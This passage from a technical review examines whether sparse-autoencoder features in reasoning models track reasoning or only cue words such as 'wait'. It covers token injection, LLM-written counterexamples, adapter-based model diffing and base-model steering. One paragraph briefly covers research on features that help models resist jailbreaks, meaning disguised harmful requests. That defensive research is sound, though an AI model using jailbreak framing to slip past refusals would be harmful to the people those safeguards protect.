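Every component moves towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any component smaller than that becomes zero, which is the same shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in ordinary SAEs. The cue loses only $\lambda/2$, however many other directions there are. The variation has a fixed total size spread over the other $k-1$ directions, so its components have a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ and get smaller as $k$ grows, while the amount subtracted from each stays the same.

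Let $u$ be the amount subtracted, measured in these standard deviations:

$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{k-1}} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Ma and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the variation's squared length survives on average, as a share of the original:

$$\text{share recovered} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

The table gives values for $\lambda = b = 1$. The last column uses an exact expression from the paper's proof, which gives even smaller values than the bound.

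| Directions ($k-1$) | Standard deviation of each component | $u$ | Bound on share recovered | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

In every row, a cue of strength 3 comes out at 2.5. With 64 directions, a component of the variation survives only if it is at least four standard deviations from zero, and at least one of the 64 does so in only about one activation in 250.

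TopK SAEs have a similar bias because they keep only a fixed number of components, even though they don't subtract anything. Ma and colleagues show that the $K$ largest components capture at most a share $\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\right)$ of the variation. With ten active features ($K = 10$) and 1,000 directions ($k = 1{,}000$), this upper bound is 17 percent.

The size of the effect depends heavily on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 instead of 1, about half of the variation remains across 64 directions, and the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

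A bigger limitation is that the proof doesn't require $v_1$ to be a word. Sparse decoding keeps whatever is stable and concentrated, and loses whatever is spread thinly. If a model used one fixed direction every time it abandoned an approach, an SAE would keep that direction just as easily as a direction for "wait". Real SAEs also have much larger dictionaries, so they could learn separate features for common kinds of step. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it can't do much more than motivate them.

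### Criteria and candidates

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it does not fire on other text just because the text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Semantic invariance: it stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording or tone but keeps the logical content.

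They used the first criterion to choose candidates. Their reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with chains of thought by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, and from General Inquiry, a set of about 6,000 questions on many subjects with written reasoning. For comparison they used the Pile, a large collection of general text. They took 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens from each source, recorded each feature's highest strength in each passage, and computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

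$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{other}}}{s_i}$$

Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates, and repeated this for 22 configurations. The main 14 cover three layers each of Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B and one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on both reasoning datasets. For the DeepSeek model, they used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. The other eight configurations cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features.

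For the same Gemma model and layer, the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 candidate features. If the method were finding features for general reasoning, we would expect much more overlap. It seems to pick up a lot that is specific to each dataset, such as subject matter or writing style.

### Injecting a few tokens

If a feature tracks reasoning, adding "wait" to a recipe should not activate it. To test this, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate feature most strongly, then inserted a few into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or inserting one three-token phrase. Three tokens are less than 5 percent of a 64-token passage. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the largest shift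 from any method, again measured by Cohen's $d$.

These are the totals for the 14 main configurations, where a feature can count twice if it was a candidate on both datasets:

| Largest shift | Label | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 614 | 44% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 167 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 255 | 18% |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 364 | 26% |

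Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90 percent of features activate after injection, depending on the configuration. These percentages are sums of the first three rows and cover the 14 main configurations. Across all 22 configurations, the share ranges from 43 percent in the two Gemma 2 models to 96 percent with one of the other rankings.

"Activate" is too strong for the weakest group. If strengths were normally distributed, a random altered passage would score higher than a random unaltered one about 56 percent of the time with a shift of 0.2 and 71 percent with a shift of 0.8, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Choosing the best of eight methods probably inflates the shifts slightly, but with 500 passages in each group, chance would rarely produce a shift as large as 0.2. Overall, a few tokens have a large effect on nearly half of the candidates and some effect on about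 three quarters.

How close the altered passages come to reasoning text depends on the measure. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics problems, the average strength was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, so injection closed almost the whole gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, a gap that injection closed by only about a third. A few very strong features probably dominate the averages. Of the main configurations, this one also had the most context-dependent features (55 of 100), so the gap may close further in others.

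### Writing counterexamples

A feature that resists injected tokens may still respond to a longer pattern, such as a sentence structure. Ma and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that activated each context-dependent feature and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then tried to separate the feature from reasoning by writing texts without reasoning that activate the feature (false positives) and paraphrases of its most strongly activating reasoning passages that fail to activate it (false negatives).

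The researchers ran each text through the model under study. A false positive counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a false negative counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. For a feature that reaches 600 on reasoning text, the limits are 300 and 30. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind. It then classified the feature using all the evidence.

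One of the clearest cases is feature 4010 at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B. It fires in a solution that begins "First, I need to consider the number of marbles" and then adds 7 and 2. It also fires on "First, I need to unlock the front door", one of Gemini's false positives. In one false negative, the same sum begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", and the feature does not fire. Its activation strength was about 677 both on text about planning a solution and on text about wiping a table. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", which seems right.

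In configurations with more than 20 context-dependent features, the researchers tested a random 20, so the 248 are a sample of the 364. Gemini classified all 248 as confounds, 236 with high confidence. It also rejected the 117 features tested in the three additional models and nine chosen with other rankings. In the two Gemma 2 models, token injection had much weaker effects and roughly half of the candidates were context-dependent, but none of the 80 tested features passed. So sensitivity to single tokens can't be the whole explanation.

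Half of the 12 less confident verdicts came from one configuration, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the mathematics problems, where Gemini was highly confident about only 14 of 20 features. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the only reasoning model in the study, so it is the model in which one would most hope to find reasoning features.

### How strict the test is

The test is very hard to pass. Gemini could write 50 paraphrases over ten rounds, and a feature could be rejected if it failed to fire on just three of them, even though it fired on the other 94 percent. Most features were much more fragile. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, though their main tables count 248, and three quarters of the 153 needed no more than two.

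The study also has no positive control, meaning a feature that is known to contribute to reasoning and so should pass its tests. One candidate is the _6 + _9 feature from Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit. This feature also activates on a citation and an astronomical table, which a language model could easily label as text without reasoning, and it might well not activate if "36 + 59" were written in words. The study's criteria would therefore probably class it as a confound, even though it is one of the best-documented calculating features in any language model.

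Gemini also guessed the patterns, wrote the texts and made the final classifications. The activation strengths are measured independently of Gemini's classifications, but the decision about whether a text contains reasoning relies on them, and Ma and colleagues don't describe a human check. Some of the published examples are doubtful. Feature 14872, also in Gemma-3-4B, fires in a solution that shares 17 candies between two children. One of its false positives is a small plan for assembling a bookshelf. It includes an inference, because the writer has to "determine which board is the bottom piece" and looks for holes near the edge. A false positive for feature 6048 begins by planning an answer to a question about sourdough bread, as a chain of thought does.

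The paraphrases, by contrast, can remove the kind of reasoning a feature represents. A false negative for feature 14872 keeps the division, 17 over 2, but states it as a finished analysis, without the first-person planning. If the feature represented planning a solution, it should fire on the bookshelf example and could reasonably not fire on the rewritten division. The criteria don't distinguish between calculating, applying a rule and managing a long solution, so a feature for one of these can fail because a text contains only another. This objection doesn't overturn the verdict on feature 4010, since "Start by noting" also opens a plan, but it weakens the claim that all 248 verdicts are equally secure.

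The 64-token limit also leaves room for only about 50 words, while a reasoning model may abandon an approach hundreds of tokens after starting it. A feature that represents "this approach has failed" might have nothing to respond to in such a short passage, and would then never become a candidate. Ma and colleagues sometimes describe the passages as chunks and sometimes as texts truncated to 64 tokens. If many were the openings of solutions, that would help explain why so many of the published features respond to variations on "First, I need to", although some of the examples clearly come from later in a solution.

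### What defenders can reply

Nobody has put Galichin and colleagues' 46 reasoning features through this procedure. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but ranked its features by Cohen's $d$ instead of ReasonScore. This gap in coverage is a weak defence of the 46 features, because ReasonScore picks features for their activity around cue words, so we should expect them to be more sensitive to injected tokens.

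A better reply is that the models in these tests only read text. When "wait" appears in the middle of a recipe, it is evidence that the writer is about to reconsider something. A feature for reconsidering might activate on that evidence even if no reconsidering follows, and a human reader could make the same mistake. How the feature behaves while the model solves a problem itself matters more, and neither injected tokens nor paraphrases test that.

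Some researchers choose features by their effects on the output instead. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) ranks features by how well they control a model's reasoning strategy. But its first step keeps only features that raise the scores of keywords for that strategy, so a feature that merely promotes one of those words could still pass. Ma and colleagues argue that steering can improve the output even when the feature doesn't represent reasoning. If a feature only makes the model more likely to write "wait", the model may then check its work because checking usually follows that word. Their own steering trial, on three features, did not improve accuracy.

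### Partial replication and alternatives

The closest thing to a replication is by Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*. They repeated the token injection on 100 features of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B that fire more often on reasoning text. They then compared the results with a measure that needs no language model as judge, based on how widely a feature's activity depends on the preceding text. For each earlier token $t$, they compute how much a small change to its embedding $x_t$ would change the feature's strength $z$, turn these influences into shares, and take the entropy:

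$$p_t = \frac{\lVert \partial z / \partial x_t \rVert^2}{\sum_s \lVert \partial z / \partial x_s \rVert^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that depends on a single token has $H = 0$, and one that depends equally on 16 tokens has $H = 4$. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored about 1, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5.

In the DeepSeek model, features with a higher $H$ were less sensitive to injected tokens, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.46 depending on the layer. Given one token-driven and one context-dependent feature, the context-dependent one had the higher $H$ 73 to 84 percent of the time. This supports Ma and colleagues' distinction, because calculating $H$ doesn't require injecting words or judging what counts as reasoning. But the difference is modest. At layer 19, $H$ averaged 4.38 for token-driven features and 4.68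 for context-dependent ones, which corresponds to about 21 and 26 tokens with equal influence, so even the token-driven features depend on more than a single word.

Lin and colleagues also changed the paraphrase test. They compared how much of a feature's activity remains after a paraphrase with how much remains after shuffling the original words, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the meaning. If a feature keeps 60 percent of its activity after a paraphrase and 20 percent after shuffling, it scores 0.4. The typical score rose steadily from the token-driven group to the context-dependent one. Every feature failed Ma and colleagues' pass-or-fail test, so its results don't show this gradient. A high score still doesn't make something a reasoning feature, since a feature for legal documents could also depend on many words and stay active after a paraphrase.

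Lin and colleagues give an example of a misleading comparison from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. An earlier study had compared plain harmful requests with disguised ones to select 25 features that help a model resist jailbreaks. When Lin and colleagues reproduced this selection, 21 of the 25 features fired almost exclusively on the first token of the plain request, so they mark the start of the text rather than its harmful content. Yet steering those 21 raised the rate of successful defence against a new kind of disguise from 51 to 91 percent, while steering the other four had no benefit.

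Wang and colleagues, who developed their chunk-level SAEs partly in response to Ma and colleagues' "wait" problem, also score a feature by averaging how often it fires on a pattern without its cue words and how often it stays inactive on the cue words without the pattern. Across five kinds of reasoning, the two token-level SAEs scored 46.6 and 25.9 percent, and versions of the Joint-Chunk SAE scored between 59.2 and 64.0 percent. A feature that never fired would score 50 percent, because it would be right on every misleading passage. The token-level features scored below that baseline, which fits Ma and colleagues' findings, and the chunk-level features scored only moderately above it.

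Other researchers still label features largely from the tokens that activate them, as Cheng and colleagues did with feature 4416 in August 2026. Token injection casts doubt on this kind of evidence.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. They allow that a feature might mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that a model might spread its reasoning over many features. Suppose a model represents "subtract the smaller number" with 20 features, each of which responds to a different wording. A paraphrase would deactivate one feature and activate another, so each feature would fail the test for semantic invariance even though the group passed. Researchers could check for this by recording which features become active when a paraphrase deactivates the original one. If the same small group kept appearing across many problems, and ablating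 the whole group stopped the model from subtracting correctly, this would be good evidence for a reasoning representation that tests of single features cannot find.

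## Comparing models before and after reasoning training

A feature that fires on "wait" could exist in any model trained on enough text that expresses hesitation, so researchers can compare a reasoning model with its base model to find out what reasoning training adds. Galichin and colleagues tried this with separately trained dictionaries, but their results were inconclusive. Newer methods avoid the need to match dictionaries, either by describing the change between the two models or by trying to reconstruct it from components.

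### Learning only the difference

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, train a sparse network on the change alone. They take a reasoning model, put the base model's MLPs back into it, and place a small transcoder beside each one. The base MLP stays frozen, so the transcoder, which they call an adapter, has to supply whatever is missing:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{mid}}) + T(x_{\text{mid}})$$

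Here $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the residual stream after the reasoning model's own attention block, and $T$ is the adapter. An ordinary transcoder needs active features on every token because it has to reproduce the MLP's full output, but an adapter can have almost none on tokens where training left that output unchanged. Hu and colleagues' adapters average between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders.

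The patched model is trained to match the reasoning model's next-token probabilities and its residual stream after every layer. A "bridging" loss, computed by passing one model's activations through the remaining layers of the other, penalises an adapter layer that works only because later adapter layers correct its errors. An L1 penalty keeps the features sparse.

Hu and colleagues trained adapters for two pairs of models. One pair is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with about 229,000 adapter features across 28 layers. The other is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with about a million features across 64 layers. They trained both sets of adapters on 50,000 solutions generated by QwQ-32B.

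The patched model keeps the reasoning model's attention, which might be enough by itself to produce reasoning. The control is therefore the reasoning model with the base MLPs and no adapter. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differs from that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Attention-only control | 28.5% |
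| Sparsest adapter (0.1 active features) | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter (10 active features) | 9.2% |
| MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row is a rough ceiling. DeepSeek trained its model on other solutions, so even ordinary fine-tuning on QwQ-32B's text leaves a gap.

The patched models can also write whole solutions, thousands of tokens long and about the same length as the reasoning model's. For the 32B pair, they nearly match the reasoning model's accuracy. The attention-only control averaged 29.4 percent across AIME 2025, AMC 2023 (an easier contest in the same series), MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, and its answers were short. The 7B adapter that Hu and colleagues studied in detail, with 1.4 active features per token, averaged 55.2 percent, but it got stuck repeating itself in 8.3 percent of its responses, compared with 0.2 percent for the reasoning model.

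### What the adapter features respond to

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini classify the features using each feature's strongest examples and the tokens it promotes. Although each feature describes something that reasoning training changed, only 9 percent seemed specific to the behaviour of reasoning models. About 48 percent looked like general language features, 37 percent responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and the rest had no clear pattern.

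These shares depend on the kind of labels that Ma and colleagues' counterexamples undermine. They also count rarely and frequently active features equally, and the reasoning-related features account for 21.5 percent of all adapter activity. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, some of the language features may reflect trivial changes, since an MLP that writes the same information in a slightly rotated direction would also need a correction.

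They then added each class of features to a minimal adapter, or removed it from the full adapter, and averaged the results over the four benchmarks. The minimal adapter contained only template features, which fire on fixed formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn.

| Features | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Template features only | 46.5% | 1,504 |
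| … adding reasoning | +3.1 | +2,729 |
| … adding technical | +1.3 | +283 |
| … adding general language | +2.0 | +898 |
| Full adapter | 55.2% | 7,216 |
| … removing reasoning | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| … removing technical | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| … removing general language | −2.7 | −2,240 |

The reasoning features had the largest absolute effect on accuracy in both tests, though there were only 16,200 of them, compared with 84,700 general language features. Hu and colleagues conclude that the technical and language features disproportionately affect accuracy, but this is true only relative to those features' effect on length. The table suggests that all three classes contribute, so the 9 percent is not all that training added.

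The first row is more surprising. Template features alone bring accuracy to 46.5 percent, two thirds of the way from the attention-only control to the full adapter, and the solutions hardly get longer. Part of this gain must come from more coherent output, because the control repeated itself in almost a third of its responses. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from features that respond to the conversation's format rather than to any step of the problem.

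### Why the model writes "Wait"

Hu and colleagues used the 7B adapter to trace one instance of hesitation. The problem, from the 2025 AIME, asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$, these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since

$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$$

The number $b + 7$ must divide 56 and be greater than 16, so it is 28 or 56. That means $b$ is 21 or 49, and the sum of these values is 70. The model reaches this answer after about 1,100 tokens, and the most likely next token is "Wait".

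In the attribution graph, the largest contributions to "Wait" come from adapter features that directly promote hesitation words. Apart from template features, very few other adapter features feed into these, and the rest of their input comes from token embeddings through the base model's parameters. Earlier hesitation words in the solution also raise the score of "Wait", which fits the tendency of language models to repeat patterns in their text.

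The answer "70" does not contribute meaningfully to "Wait", and the graph contains no adapter features for checking a result or for uncertainty about it. Hu and colleagues infer that training added a reflex that base-model representations trigger, rather than a verification step that leads to "Wait". They found similar graphs for a "Wait" in the middle of a solution and for one where the model detects a typo in the prompt.

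The inference is reasonable for the part of the model the graph covers. The graph treats the base model only as a path for influence between adapter features, so a check inside the base MLPs would not appear as a node. Hu and colleagues say they cannot rule out such a check. The answer was also correct, which makes this a weak test of error detection. A more informative test would be to replace 70 with a wrong sum, such as 71, and see whether "Wait" becomes more likely.

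### Removing the hesitation features

To test the account beyond single prompts, Hu and colleagues collected all 4,812 adapter features that have "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most. They added 811 template features, for a total of 5,623, or 2.5 percent of the adapter. Removing them all cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and shortened responses by more than half.

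The fall in "wait" was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers chose most of these features for promoting such words. The opposite experiment, adding features to the attention-only control, gives better evidence. "Wait" appeared 1.5 times per 1,000 tokens with the hesitation features alone and 0.2 times with the template features alone. With both, the rate returned to about 5.5 and the responses reached three quarters of their full length, so the two groups work together, as the graph suggested. Modifying 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

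Accuracy did not change on MATH500, AMC 2023 or GPQA Diamond. On AIME 2025, it fell from 26 to 20 percent, a loss of 18 correct answers in 300 attempts. Most of the hesitation therefore seems unnecessary on problems the model can solve, but some of it may help on the hardest ones. The template features add 17 points when they are the only adapter features present, but a full adapter without them does nearly as well, so other features can evidently take over their role.

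These results all came from the adapter copy. Hu and colleagues also tested the original model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by subtracting half the output of the same features. Responses again became shorter, but accuracy fell somewhat more than in the adapter copy. Subtracting the full output made the text incoherent.

### Features active just before "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues looked at the same moment in another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with a crosscoder trained on layer 15 of that model and its base. They estimated how much each of the 32,768 features contributes to the probability of "wait" at the token just before it:

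$$m_j = P(\text{wait}) - P(\text{wait} \mid z_j = 0)$$

A positive $m_j$ means ablating the feature would make "wait" less likely. Computing this effect exactly would take one run of the model per feature, so they used a linear approximation based on the gradient. They examined the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

The two models shared many of the features that promote "wait" and many of those that suppress it. The features that seemed specific to the reasoning model were more often suppressors than promoters. If that classification holds, training taught the model when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it. Troitskii and colleagues advise caution because sorting features by the length of their decoder directions is error-prone. Hu and colleagues cite the same weakness as a reason to prefer adapters, which are designed to represent only what training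 changed.

Steering had mixed results. On a problem about finding three primes that sum to 100, pushing some of the suppressing features made the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer. Pushing the promoting features often produced only "wait wait wait", so these may be features for the word itself. The researchers also steered three suppressing features and one promoting feature on 100 MATH500 problems, of which the unsteered model got 81 right. The model got between 79 and 84 right with the suppressing features, but only 61 with the promoting one. All four made the solutions longer, by 21 to 45 percent.

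These results only partly fit the hesitation circuit. The states before "wait" influence what kind of text follows, which a simple reflex would not require. But the steering examples come from a single problem, and Troitskii and colleagues did not trace what activates the features. A feature that makes a model write "let me start over" may respond to a failed approach or just to the end of a paragraph.

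### Building a reasoning model from its base

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce a reasoning model by steering its base model, rather than taking the reasoning model apart. They call this constructive model diffing in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. If a base model solves problems like a reasoning model after a little steering, it must already have been able to carry out most of the steps.

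The researchers begin with a taxonomy of reasoning steps. They average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its solutions and train a very small SAE on the averages. The SAE has between 5 and 50 features, and at most three are active per sentence. An SAE this small acts as a clustering method. A language model then gives the clusters names, typically ones like "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and "Answer Declarations". The clusters are fairly stable when the researchers retrain the SAE.

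Next, they train one steering vector $v_c$ in the base model for each category $c$. The base model reads a solution by the reasoning model, and the researchers find the positions where it would have chosen a different next token. They adjust the vectors to make the reasoning model's choice more likely at those positions. A small network $\alpha$ sets the strength:

$$x' = x + \alpha(x, c)\, v_c$$

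To solve a new problem, the base model generates the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where their next-token predictions differ, the SAE assigns a category to the reasoning model's activation, and the base model receives the corresponding vector but still generates the token itself.

In one example, steering leads Qwen2.5-32B to the correct answer on a problem it otherwise gets wrong. The problem is to find the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ for a quadratic $ax^2 + bx + c$ that stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1. The steered model first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, and then tries $a = 8$, $b = -8$, $c = 1$. These values satisfy the condition and give 17, the correct answer.

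The table shows accuracy on MATH500 in percent. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models. "Recovered" is the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that steering closes.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
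| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
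| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

The average recovery across this benchmark, GSM8K and a further set of 1,000 MATH problems is about 76 percent for the four reinforcement-trained models and 8 percent for the four distilled ones, or 11 percent with QwQ-32B included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms.

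The percentage of a gap that steering recovers can mislead when models have gaps of different sizes. Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's score by only 9 points, so there was little to recover. The fairest comparison is between ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B, which share a base model and have gaps of similar size. Steering recovered about 21 points for ORZ-32B and 5 for R1-Distill-32B, so unequal gaps do not fully explain the contrast.

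### Does the reasoning model do the work?

The main objection to this experiment is that the reasoning model takes part in every solution. It processes each token, and its activations determine where to steer and with which vector. If the base model makes a mistake that the reasoning model detects, the disagreement between the two models passes that information to the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues ran four controls on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500.

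| Condition | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B |
|---|---|
| Full method | about 77% for both |
| Random category at each position | 20–28% |
| Random directions instead of the trained vectors | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |

The controls show that the directions, categories and positions all matter, and that a disturbance of the right size is not enough. None of them answers the objection. Recovery collapses when the categories and positions are randomized, which removes exactly the information that the reasoning model supplies.

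Venhoff and colleagues also argue that steering is too infrequent to supply answers, because the reinforcement-trained pairs use it on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. A rough calculation suggests that even this much steering could convey an answer. In a 500-token solution with 25 steered positions and 15 categories, the choice of categories alone can carry $25 \times \log_2 15 \approx 98$ bits, while a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about 10. Nobody trained the vectors to encode answers, so a literal code is very unlikely, but signaling that a step needs rechecking takes far fewer bits and may be enough for the model to solve the problem.

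Research on single tokens supports this worry. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning affects only 1 to 3 percent of token positions, and that correcting the base model at those positions recovers a large fraction of the gain in accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaces a few of a base model's tokens with the reinforcement-trained model's choices. This produces more varied solutions than the trained model does, and solves more problems when each is attempted 256 times. Changing a few well-chosen tokens can evidently change the outcome, and Venhoff and colleagues intervene at more positions than that.

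But *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* also offers a partial defence, because it found that the better token was always among the base model's five most likely choices and that the base model's own uncertainty was enough to identify the positions, without a trained model. A version of constructive model diffing that used this uncertainty as its trigger would test much more strongly what base models can do alone. As it stands, the experiment supports the claim that base models can carry out many of the steps when something else chooses them. Choosing the steps is a large part of solving a hard problem, so "learning when" may be a bigger achievement than the title suggests.

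### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, covered mostly distilled models. It reported that steering recovered up to 91 percent of the gap, and concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms before any reasoning training. The later version adds the ORZ models and limits this conclusion to reinforcement learning. The GSM8K results differ sharply between the two versions for the pairs that appear in both.

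| Reasoning model | Base score, 2025 | Recovered, 2025 | Base score, 2026 | Recovered, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-8B | 37.8 | 56% | 45.6 | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 90.8 | 65% | 77.3 | 22% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 92.6 | 82% | 69.4 | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.6 | 58% | 69.7 | 29% |

Some of the early percentages were based on very small gaps. For R1-Distill-32B, 82 percent meant 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gap. The 2026 version also gives the base model a bare prompt, with only the question and space for an answer, so that the prompt itself doesn't induce reasoning.

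That choice may overstate what steering adds. In the 2025 version, the unsteered Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6 percent on GSM8K, well above the 78.4 percent it reached in the 2026 version with steering from R1-Distill-32B. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a better prompt would probably close part of the gap in the later version. Steering may then get credit for making the base model work in steps and state its answer. For ORZ-0.5B on GSM8K, "Answer Declarations" accounted for 32 percent of the steered positions.

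In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a clear case where the recovered gap is mostly formatting. They trained one shared SAE on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the boundaries between steps. The researchers then added these features' directions to the starting model.

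| Model | Correct and in the required format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 60.0% |

By the first measure, steering recovers the entire gain. However, accuracy changed only modestly when the researchers ignored the format, so most of the recovered gain came from putting the answer where the grader checks for it. Venhoff and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because a language model grades the answers and agrees closely with human graders.

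Longer reinforcement learning can do more than this. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy measured without regard to format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. But the new successes may not involve new abilities. For a related model, they took 29 GSM8K problems that the base version got wrong and the trained version got right. In 64 attempts at each problem, the base version solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate was 23.5 percent per attempt.

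### Whether distillation adds new mechanisms

Hu and colleagues find that hesitation in a distilled model relies largely on computation already present in its base model, while Venhoff and colleagues find that distillation adds new mechanisms. Both findings can be right, because hesitation is only one behaviour and apparently doesn't produce most of the accuracy. Removing the hesitation features from the adapter while keeping the other 97.5 percent left accuracy unchanged on three benchmarks. The new mechanisms could be among the remaining features, for example in the large technical class.

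Both studies include QwQ-32B. An adapter with less than one active feature per token nearly matches its accuracy, but steering with category vectors recovers only 14 to 29 percent of the gap. The adapter has a million features across 64 layers, while the steering method has at most 50 vectors and applies them at one layer. The change from training can therefore be sparse on each token but far too varied overall for a short list of categories to capture.

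This also suggests that recovery may be low because the vectors are poor, a possibility Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH500, 82 percent of the steered positions fell into the category "Problem Restatement" and 17 percent into "Metacognitive Markers". Steering that mostly prompts a model to restate the question is unlikely to close much of the gap, whatever the base model can do. The 32B distilled model used a wider range of categories and still recovered little, so this can't fully explain the low recovery.

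Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, provide separate evidence for the contrast. They trained two models from the same base on the same data, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitating a teacher's solutions, and compared each with the base through a crosscoder. For each feature $k$, they computed

$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

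where $d_k$ is the feature's decoder direction in each model. A value of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, and a value above 0.8 means that its direction is more than four times as large in the tuned model. Most features were close to 0.5 in both comparisons. Imitation produced a substantial number above 0.8, and reinforcement learning very few. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once gave the same pattern, as did a comparison with a Llama model.

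Because the training was controlled, this comparison is better evidence than one between models from different companies. It still relies on the size of decoder directions, so some of the apparently new features may be old ones that imitation training rotated or rescaled. That would be a real difference between the two kinds of training, but not necessarily a new mechanism.

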